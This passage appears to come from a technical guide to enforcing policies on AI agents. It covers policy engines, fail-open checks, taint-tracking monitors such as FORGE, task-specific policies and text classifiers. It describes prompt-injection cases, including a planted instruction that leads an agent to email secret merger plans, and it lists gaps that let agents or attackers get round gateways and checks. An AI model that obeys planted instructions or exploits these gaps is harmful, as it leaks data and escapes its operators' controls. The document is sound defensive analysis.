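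The engine accepts Rego and Cedar, but its own rules are simpler. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), describes rules that compare one field with one value, as in "amount greater than 200", and then allow or deny the action. A rule can't combine two conditions, so the airline would write three deny rules, one each for unverified customers, amounts above €200 and flights already flown. The engine sorts the rules by a priority number and follows the first one that matches.

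The two systems treat the same situations differently:

| Situation | Cedar | Agent OS draft, standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | Deny | Allow |
| A permission and a prohibition both apply | Deny | The rule with the higher priority decides |
| A field that a prohibition needs is missing | The engine skips the rule and reports an error | The condition counts as false, with no error |
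| Nobody has loaded any rules | Deny | Allow |

Under the standard settings, the airline's three deny rules would let a refund through if the refund tool's field was named `refund_amount` and the rule checked for `amount`. Microsoft warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although nothing restricts it. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode in which every permitted action needs an explicit allow rule. Teams can also choose a setting in which one denial blocks an action even if other rules allow it.

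Large organisations can place rules in a hierarchy of folders. Under the draft specification, a rule in a subfolder cannot override a denial of the same name in a parent folder, but a subfolder can be set to inherit nothing, which removes all of the parent's rules. A subfolder could apparently also add an allow rule with a new name and a higher priority, which the engine would reach first. An organisation that relies on central prohibitions should restrict who can edit the files in subfolders.

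The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action worked. An approved refund that failed at the payment provider would still appear as allowed, so the airline needs the provider's records to know who received money.

Microsoft is replacing this policy layer in version 5.0, now in public preview. Its *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points in an agent's run at which the application requests a verdict, including before and after each tool call. The verdict can also be to escalate or to change the content, for example by redacting it. Microsoft argues that OPA and Cedar alone are not enough, because neither specifies when to check an agent, which facts to collect or how to carry out the verdict.

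### Failing open and failing closed

A check can itself fail, for example because the policy server doesn't respond or a rule contains an error. A check fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action doesn't.

Failing closed, which means blocking the action when the check can't run, is usually right for actions that can do serious or permanent harm. If the policy server is down for ten minutes, the airline's customers wait ten minutes for refunds. A check that fails open would leave the agent without limits during that time, and anyone who can make the check crash could get around it. Where a delay can injure someone, as with medical records, the clinicians' emergency override has to work even when the policy server is down.

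It can be hard to tell from documentation whether a product allows or denies an action when its policy check fails. Microsoft's draft specification requires Agent OS to deny an action when evaluation produces an unexpected error, including an error in communicating with an external engine. But under another part of the same draft, the engine skips any external engine that returns an error and, if all of them do, applies the default action, which is normally to allow. If the airline kept its flown-flight rule on an OPA server, the second instruction would allow refunds on flown tickets whenever that server was down. The new specification is clearer because any runtime error results in a denial. A team can test any product by disconnecting the policy server in a test environment and requesting a refund that the rules forbid.

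### What four checks achieved on airline tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how such checks affect an agent's work. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the booking tools don't enforce the written policy. A program scores each run by whether the booking database ends up in the correct state. The main agent was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. In 78% of its failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the conversation would have seen no sign of the failure.

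Reddy and colleagues wrote four deterministic checks that read the database but can't change it:

- The cancellation check refuses to cancel a booking if its fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule that out.
- The baggage check refuses changes that charge wrongly for free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger check refuses any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first check refuses changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked at in the current session.

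When a call is refused, the agent receives a structured reason. The checks fail open, meaning that a call goes ahead if the check itself hits an error, so these errors don't add false blocks.

The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times without the checks and five times with them, or 250 runs per condition. A replication used new random seeds and 15 attempts per task. Smaller experiments tested GPT-5.2 and a set of retail tasks.

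| Experiment | Runs per condition | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, airline | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, airline, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail tasks | 64 | 62.5% | 57.8% |

The first gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2, and the replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from lucky seeds. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts in 26% of tasks with checks, compared with 8% without them.

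If the checks caused the gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. They did so in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success in those rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each group by its number of tasks gives the total:

(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) / 50 = 12.4

The first group contributes 10.0 points of this and the second 2.4. The 2.4 points are probably chance, because a check that blocks nothing can't change a run, and the confidence interval for the second group includes zero. The effect of the checks is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 12.

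### How often the checks were right

Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as false if the solution makes the same change. They also measured how success changed when they removed one check from a set of five, which included a further check on basic economy fares.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
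|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage check blocked 42 actions, and 40 of those blocks were wrong. An organisation that counted every blocked action as a prevented violation would have recorded 42 prevented violations.

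The cancellation check made no mistakes, but its 161 blocks come from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks, so they represent far fewer distinct situations. Reddy and colleagues conclude that this check accounts for almost all of the gain. The removal test supports this only weakly, because success fell by just 2 points when the check was removed. Another check may have blocked some of the same cancellations, or the removal figures may be too noisy to rely on.

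One task provides better evidence for the cancellation check. In it, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several configurations of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with the checks handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. Better instructions would probably not have helped, because the model was wrong about the booking, not the policy.

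### How far the results apply

The result for GPT-5.2 is weaker. Its gain of 10.4 points has a confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. In three tasks, the checks blocked an action and the agent did worse than it did without them. Hong and colleagues put their own checks around the same airline tools and found a gain of only 2 points for GPT-5. The checks still stop forbidden changes, but it is therefore uncertain how much they help stronger agents complete their tasks.

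The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Current models probably attempt fewer forbidden changes, so the checks would have less to correct.

The retail tasks served as a control. The retail tools already refuse forbidden requests and return an error, so the added checks mostly repeated what the tools did. Success fell by 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked retries after the agent had corrected its request. An organisation that can build a rule into the tool doesn't need a second copy at the gateway, and the copy adds another place for mistakes.

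Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result comes from a single set of tasks, which they used both to write the checks and to test them. They looked for a second suitable benchmark but found none. They didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining the refusal, so part of the gain may come from the explanation.

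A vendor's figures also depend on the choice of tasks. The same checks raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they involved many violations of this kind.

### When the facts are wrong

A policy engine can't detect that the facts it receives are false. If the booking system takes an hour to mark a flight as flown, a customer who asks for a refund just after take-off will get one. Comparing the scheduled departure with the current time would prevent this, but the engine would also refuse refunds for delayed flights still waiting at the gate.

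The facts in the check must also match what the tool does. Suppose the refund function ignores the amount in the call and always returns the full fare. If the agent requests €150 on a €900 ticket, the check passes but the airline pays €900.

Facts that the agent can influence are a particular risk. Microsoft warns that if the program that collects the facts runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could alter them. For high-security uses, it recommends running the policy engine in a separate process or attaching signatures to the facts. Microsoft says version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's package for the .NET platform no longer relies on an agent identifier that arrives with the request, which an agent could have used to pass as one with more permissions.

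### Routes around the gateway

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes AgentCore's guarantee as covering actions that pass through the gateway, so it doesn't cover database commands that an agent runs directly. Microsoft similarly describes its toolkit as application middleware and recommends adding containers and network restrictions.

The most reliable remedy is to give the refund function's credentials to the gateway and not to the agent, so that the agent can't issue refunds by another route. Agents can also accumulate access over time, so the organisation has to keep checking what they hold. In an example from Microsoft, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, when an attacker who takes over the agent could use it. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track such credentials, so the organisation has to make them expire.

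The gateway also needs protection. AWS's refund tutorial turns off login at the gateway for simplicity, so anyone who knows the address can send a refund request directly, and a rule that permits refunds below $1,000 would allow any request under that amount. AWS tells readers to require authorisation in production.

### Agents that can't recover from a refusal

When a check blocks a forbidden action, the customer still needs an answer. In one of the airline tasks, the checks repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

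The content of the refusal probably matters. In the AWS medical tutorial, the agent receives only a message that policy enforcement denied the call, which gives it nothing to correct. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an integration of Microsoft's software with another agent framework, adds a "steer" verdict that sends the agent guidance instead of only blocking the call. For Chloe's €260 request, the guidance could be to offer a transfer to an employee. More detail can also help a dishonest customer, because an agent that learns the exact limit may reveal it, and the customer could then request €199 to stay under it.

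Some agents will fail even with good guidance, so the enforcement point should count refusals within a conversation and escalate to a person after two or three. This also helps when the rule is wrong, as with the baggage check, where a customer with a valid request could otherwise argue with the agent indefinitely.

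## Rules that depend on earlier steps and on where data came from

Suppose an agent proposes an email to a supplier that says "Revenue was €4.2 million last year." The email is harmless if the agent took the figure from the company's published annual report, but the policy forbids it if the figure came from unreleased draft accounts. The tool call has the same recipient, subject and body in both cases, so a check that receives only the call must allow both or block both.

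Searching the body for confidential text won't reliably solve this, because the agent may have summarised or translated the file. A reviewer who sees only the finished email has the same difficulty. Cedar evaluates each request independently, so another program would have to record what the agent had read. The company needs a stateful rule, whose verdict depends on earlier steps as well as the proposed action. Such a rule can trace where the data came from or restrict which sequences of actions the agent may take.

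### Tracing an email to its sources

FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in an event graph. An arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from everything in the history the model received, since nobody can tell which parts the model used. Events from another agent working at the same time get no arrow to this message unless that agent passed something on.

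The organisation writes its rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second line refers back to `Tainted`, so it follows a chain of influence of any length. The next two lines do the same for secret data. The last line denies any message that carries both labels and is addressed to an outsider.

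In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address, and the agent follows it:

| Event | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2. The agent asks to read the vendor's document | No | No |
| 3. The document arrives with the planted instruction | Yes | No |
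| 4. The agent asks to read an internal file | Yes | No |
| 5. The file's confidential contents arrive | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The agent proposes an email to an outsider | Yes | Yes |

FORGE holds the email until the graph includes everything that led to it, then applies the rules. Both labels have reached event 6, so FORGE blocks the email and gives the agent the reason. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would be tainted but not secret, and this rule would not block it.

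The rule would also let an agent that had read nothing untrusted send a confidential file to an outsider. That may suit a company that trusts its employees' own requests and only wants to stop prompt injection. In the draft accounts example, the policy forbids the email no matter who asked for it, so the company would have to delete `Tainted(a)` from the last line.

### How FORGE performed

FORGE's developers tested a version of this example with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The planted text said that a compliance audit required the agent to forward top-secret merger plans. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE's rule against tainted secrets, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task in all five runs. Five runs of one attack are a small test, but the rule should also stop other versions of the attack,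 as long as FORGE intercepts every email and records every relevant event. With the rule, the average run took 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3, partly because a blocked agent tries again, and cost less than half a cent.

They also tried a simpler policy in which files, agents and recipients have clearance levels, and an agent may email only people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. This stopped the leak too, and runs took under 8 seconds. But the email rule doesn't depend on what the agent has read, so an agent with secret clearance couldn't send an outsider even a public file.

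Stateful rules can also enforce ordinary business procedures, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench four times each, with and without FORGE. Average success rose with FORGE from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's success on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

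The airline gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something. The success rate in those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern with their four airline checks, but with weaker models. Running times rose by less than 7% and API costs by less than 4%, and a typical check took under a millisecond.

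A rule that depends on earlier steps can still be too loose. FORGE's airline rules require the customer to confirm a change, but they accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, whichever booking it was for. If a customer agreed to change one flight and the agent then cancelled a different one, the cancellation would satisfy the confirmation rule.

Approvals need the same care. In another test, agents researching drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Each approval was valid only for the agent session that obtained it, so agents often had to ask again. The average cost of a run rose from 5.9 cents without FORGE to 7.1 cents with it.

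### A policy for each task

An organisation writes FORGE's rules in advance and applies them to every task. Such rules are harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because sending money is right if the user asked for a refund but theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes a separate policy for each task.

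Before the agent starts, a language model writes the policy using only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It doesn't see the emails or web pages that the agent will read, so text planted there can't influence this initial policy. The policy is a regular expression, a kind of pattern that programmers normally use to match characters in text. Here it describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. A dot means "then", a plus sign between two calls means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times".

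One example request is "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Nor can the policy name the recipient and amount, because nobody has looked them up yet. Sapien lets a policy refer to results that will arrive later. In its notation, the refund policy could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
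send_money(
  recipient = PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
  amount    = PREDICATE(received_last_week)
)
```

The `@history` part stores the list of transactions when it arrives. The two predicates are short Python functions, written by the same model, that compare the proposed recipient and amount with that list.

Suppose the list shows that Dana sent €40 on Tuesday. The agent can't pay anyone before fetching the list, because the pattern begins with `list_transactions`. It can then pay Dana €40. A payment to someone who isn't on the list fails the first predicate, and a payment of €4,000 to Dana fails the second. A second €40 refund, which AgentCore's refund rule would allow, also fails because the pattern contains only one payment.

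The policy above still has a gap. If a stranger sent one cent last week, the stranger counts as a sender and €40 as an amount received, so a hijacked agent could send Dana's €40 to the stranger. A safe policy has to check that the recipient and the amount come from the same transaction. Even then, "the person who sent me money" would be ambiguous, and Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request.

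A call can also fit a policy in more than one way. If a task involves forwarding an invoice and answering Bob's question, both parts may begin with an inbox search. Sapien keeps each consistent interpretation of the searches until a later call rules it out.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", can't be turned into a full policy at the start. Here Sapien permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest of the policy blank. Once the list arrives, the policy-writing model uses its contents to write the rest. The user has delegated the instructions to the list, so anyone who can edit it can change what the agent may do.

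Sapien doesn't check whether a user's request should be allowed. If an employee asks for a payment that company policy forbids, Sapien will write a policy that permits it. A company would therefore also need its own fixed rules.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and a set of attacker goals. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, often with dozens of steps, and more than 600 tools. It has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote some that involve misusing the tools and data each task needs.

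Most security tests plant instructions and count how often the agent obeys them, so a policy looks better when the model resists them. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a model-written list of permitted tools for each task.

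| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. It fails far more often on Toolathlon, where Sapien's conditions on arguments and order matter more. Even so, Sapien left 15% to 38% of Toolathlon attacks possible, depending on the model that wrote the policy.

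Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

Sapien's wrongful blocks often happened because the model that wrote the policy had guessed wrong about data it couldn't see. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 blocks, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Many of the AgentDojo blocks stopped the one action the task required, so the agent had no alternative.

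Sapien's main drawback is that it makes tasks take longer. On the full Toolathlon set, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, while checking a call against the fixed parts of a policy takes less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, average times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model. A customer waiting in a chat would notice that delay, but it may not matter for a task that runs overnight.

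### Why shell commands are harder

The Toolathlon tests excluded a tool that ran arbitrary Python code. The arguments of a `send_money` call show its effect, but a call to run a program may do anything the program can do. Shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to control a computer, have the same problem.

In one case study, FORGE blocks a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have passed on every recent edit. It detects publication by the text "git push" in the command, so it could miss a push from a script the agent saved earlier.

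*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system, which handles every program start, file access and network connection, whichever script caused it. ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and network addresses, and copies the labels as data moves. If a program reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label. A rule can then block any program with that label from connecting to the internet.

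ActPlane can also require an agent to run the tests before committing (saving a set of code changes to the project's history). Its rule blocks a commit unless the test program has finished successfully since the agent last changed a source file, because that change may have broken the code.

Rules of this kind are common in software projects. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 policies. Of these, 16% depended on more than one event, and 81% of the projects had at least one such policy.

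To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules and wrote five short coding episodes for each, two that complied with the rule and three that broke it. Some violations were direct, while others took place inside a script or another file. An episode counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation, or if compliant work went ahead without wrongful interference.

| Method | Correct episodes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant episodes handled wrongly (of 76) |
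|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| A language model judging each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Data tracking at the tool level | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from detecting violations inside scripts and other files, which the methods that checked only tool calls missed almost entirely. Without explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (75% against 77%), but the agent then complied in only about a third of those cases. This suggests that compliance depends heavily on the explanation, a question that the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues left open. Explanations can also do harm. ActPlane handled 18 compliant episodes wrongly with explanations and one without, perhaps because agents followed badly written rules and abandoned permitted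 work.

The checks themselves add little running time. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a typical agent workload. In the most demanding test, compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded took up to 8.4% longer.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) describes another approach to shell commands. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. Its policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved seven properties of their test policy, including that secret data never enters the agent's working context if none was there at the start. The proofs cover permitted sequences of commands of any length, which testing cannot do. But they apply to Tether's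 description of what each command did, so they would not reveal a mistake in that description.

Sistla and colleagues also discuss Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026 to extend Cedar with rules about earlier tool calls. Dogwood keeps a history of events but attaches no lasting labels to files, so its rules can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

### The cost of cautious tracking

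A tracking system can't detect which inputs a model used, so it has to treat everything the model has read as something that could have influenced its output. Once an agent has opened one untrusted page, the system may label all of the agent's later actions as tainted, including those the page didn't influence.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured the effect of this caution by comparing two policies on AgentDojo. One, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, labels the agent's whole context and blocks any consequential action once the context contains untrusted text. The other traces where each argument of an action came from. If a user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a web page, the FIDES policy blocks the email because the page is untrusted. The argument-level policy can allow it because the user asked for an email and supplied Alice's address.

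The agent was GPT-4o. In all four conditions below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduces prompt injection.

| Added protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
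| FORGE, individual arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |
| FORGE, whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |

Task completion was 29 percentage points lower when the policy labelled the whole context than when it traced arguments, and labelling the whole context was probably no more secure. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked every harmful call. Excluding those, the attack success rate was 0.3% for the whole-context policy and 0.2% for the argument-level one.

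Even the argument-level policy blocked about a quarter of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. A simple tool list blocked fewer, so it may be the better choice where a successful attack would do little damage. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably follow fewer planted instructions. These attack rates aren't comparable with Sapien's, because they measure what the agent did rather than what a hijacked agent could have done.

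Tether's false blocks show the same problem on coding tasks. It blocked 2.3% of legitimate runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another, or 74 of 1,590 in total. In 17 of the 74, the agent had searched a whole folder for a word. The search opened files marked secret, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked later actions. Another 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, some of which an organisation might want to block anyway. The false-block rate may be higher elsewhere, because the researchers refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks and counted only runs in which Tether could interpret every action.

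A 4.7% rate of false blocks can also be a problem when hostile runs are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 runs were hostile and Tether blocked all 10, it would block about 470 legitimate runs as well. About 98% of the blocks would then be false, and someone reviewing them might stop looking carefully.

Organisations can limit how far labels spread. In ActPlane, labels on programs and files are permanent, but an agent can start a new process that doesn't inherit them. Tether doesn't label the agent's context when a command copies one file directly to another, because the contents never enter that context. Organisations can also start a new agent session for each task, and keep confidential files out of sessions in which the agent needs to email outsiders.

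### What the tracking doesn't cover

All these systems check actions, so they can miss harm in the text an agent writes. In FORGE's AgentDojo tests with the repeated request, the only attacks that took effect made the agent recommend an attacker's hotel in its final reply. The reply involved no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to block.

More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien left possible also depended on the meaning of text. One attacker goal in the Toolathlon tests was to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" while the agent compiled interview feedback. A rule can check that the agent read the right notes and wrote to the right file, but not that the summary is faithful to the notes. Sapien can ask a language model to check this, although the researchers assumed in their security tests that an attacker would always fool the model.

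Each system also can't track some activity. FORGE doesn't record network connections made outside the software libraries it monitors. ActPlane can miss a change that happens inside a separate service, such as a database. Tether can't yet trace data through databases or background processes, so an organisation would have to block them entirely or accept the gap.

Tracking also requires someone to label the sources correctly. If nobody has marked the draft accounts as confidential, FORGE will treat the €4.2 million figure as public and let the email through.

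## Filters that judge text

Some policies concern what an AI system says. An airline might forbid its AI agent from repeating a customer's card number, giving medical advice, or promising compensation the customer isn't entitled to. Controls on tool calls miss such breaches in ordinary replies, so the airline also needs a filter that checks the text.

### Patterns for identifiers

The simplest filter searches a text for strings that match a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row, and returns their positions. A program can then block the message or redact the matching strings. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes input checks that mask sensitive data before the model receives it. A pattern filter produces no score, so there is no threshold to set, and the person who writes the pattern decides how strict the filter is.

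Card numbers suit this method because their last digit is a checksum, which a program can calculate from the other digits. Only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this check, so the check removes most false matches, such as parcel numbers. The filter still misses card numbers that customers spell out in words, and it is little use for names and home addresses, which have no fixed format.

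### Classifiers for topics and personal data

A program usually needs a classifier to find a name or recognise medical advice in a text. The classifier scores the text in each of its categories, and the program flags the text if a score exceeds a threshold. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank that trained its own language model to sort customers' messages into categories such as privacy breaches and harmful language.

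An organisation can set a filter's threshold only if the filter provides a score. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of 19 guardrails, notes that Microsoft's and Amazon's services did not provide one, so a buyer could not choose an exact threshold.

Models with similar overall scores can perform very differently at the threshold an organisation needs. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its own classifier with a DeepSeek model. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of breaches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to limit false alarms also misses many harmful requests. A buyer should therefore ask how much a filter catches at a false-alarm rate the organisation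 can tolerate.

A threshold may also perform worse on new text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of writing text. Thresholds chosen to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts in one set refused 14% in another.

Classifiers also detect some kinds of violation much less reliably than others. In *BELLS-O* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service detected between 38% and 95% of harmful responses, depending on the category. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in one collection but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both.

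### Models that read a policy

Other filters receive the organisation's written policy along with the text, so the organisation can change a requirement without retraining the model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model of this kind. It takes a user's message and, optionally, an image, the assistant's reply and a policy in ordinary prose. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and took about 33 milliseconds on average in tests with custom policies.

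The model can also write out its reasoning, which helps people review its verdicts but did not consistently make them more accurate. Its false alarms were concentrated on documents such as forms and scanned pages, which can resemble private data. An airline whose customers send in photographs of their passports should test for such false alarms.

Jev can also read a policy and return a probability for each rule. The organisation sets the threshold. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gave Jev a written policy for ranking customer requests by priority. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between wordings of the same policy. Its probabilities were also too cautious on most questions, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being right. An organisation should therefore retest its threshold whenever someone rewords a rule.

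### Checking an answer by logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare an answer with rules written in formal logic. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave, and the assistant says they are eligible.

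Several language models translate this exchange into three statements: the employee is full-time, has 18 months of service and is eligible. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares them with the rule. The main results are:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the answer |
| INVALID | The rules contradict the answer |
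| SATISFIABLE | The answer could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has stated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts or the rules contradict each other |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about what the text means |

Here the result is VALID. If the employee had only six months of service and the assistant still said yes, most readers would call that answer wrong. But the result would be SATISFIABLE, because the rule describes who is eligible and doesn't exclude anyone else. To get INVALID, the employer would have to add a rule that only full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible.

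The solver's step is mathematically sound, so errors come from the rules or the translation. The customer sets a confidence threshold, the share of models whose translations of the text must match in meaning. A high threshold reduces translation errors but can't eliminate them, because all the models may mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

The check also does not cover anything the rules have no variable for. In an AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The result may be VALID if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS recommends treating that as a warning.

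According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but never blocks anything itself. The customer's application must then send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. The service supports only US English, and it needs the complete answer, so an application can't check an answer while the model is still writing it.

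### Dialogue rules in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, combines model judgements with programmed rules for a conversation. Developers write these rules, called flows, in a language named Colang. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the toolkit originally worked.

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent whether it is safe to fly two weeks after surgery. A language model summarises the message in a short standard phrase, such as "ask medical advice", guided by similar examples from the developers. The program then looks for a flow that begins with this phrase. If the flow's next step is "refuse medical advice", the model writes the refusal. If no flow matches, the model decides what to do next.

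The flow is fixed, but a model determines whether it applies. If the model summarises the message as "ask about travel dates", the medical rule never takes effect. Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo produced many variants of the standard phrases, and recommended matching similar phrases as well as identical ones.

The toolkit could also use a model to check whether a message or reply was harmful. In a 2023 test with GPT-3.5-turbo, checking both input and output this way blocked nearly 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the toolkit, the model refused 93% of the harmful requests. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The harmful requests were also those with the highest harm scores in the dataset, so subtler ones would probably have been harder to catch. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

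NVIDIA has since added a simpler design that doesn't need dialogue flows. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21 describe an optional engine that runs classifiers in parallel to detect harmful content, off-topic requests and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to the *Release Notes* for version 0.24, each check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or change the text. The engine also now blocks streamed output if a check fails to run, and it reports an error when it can't interpret a content-safety model's response, which it could previously treat as a pass.

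### When breaches are rare

Suppose an organisation's AI system handles 100,000 messages a day and 0.5% of them break policy. A filter catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Permitted messages | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 1,470 alarms (32%) are correct. If the organisation blocks every flagged message, it will block about two permitted messages for every breach. That may be acceptable if the agent can rewrite its reply, but not if a patient's urgent question goes unanswered.
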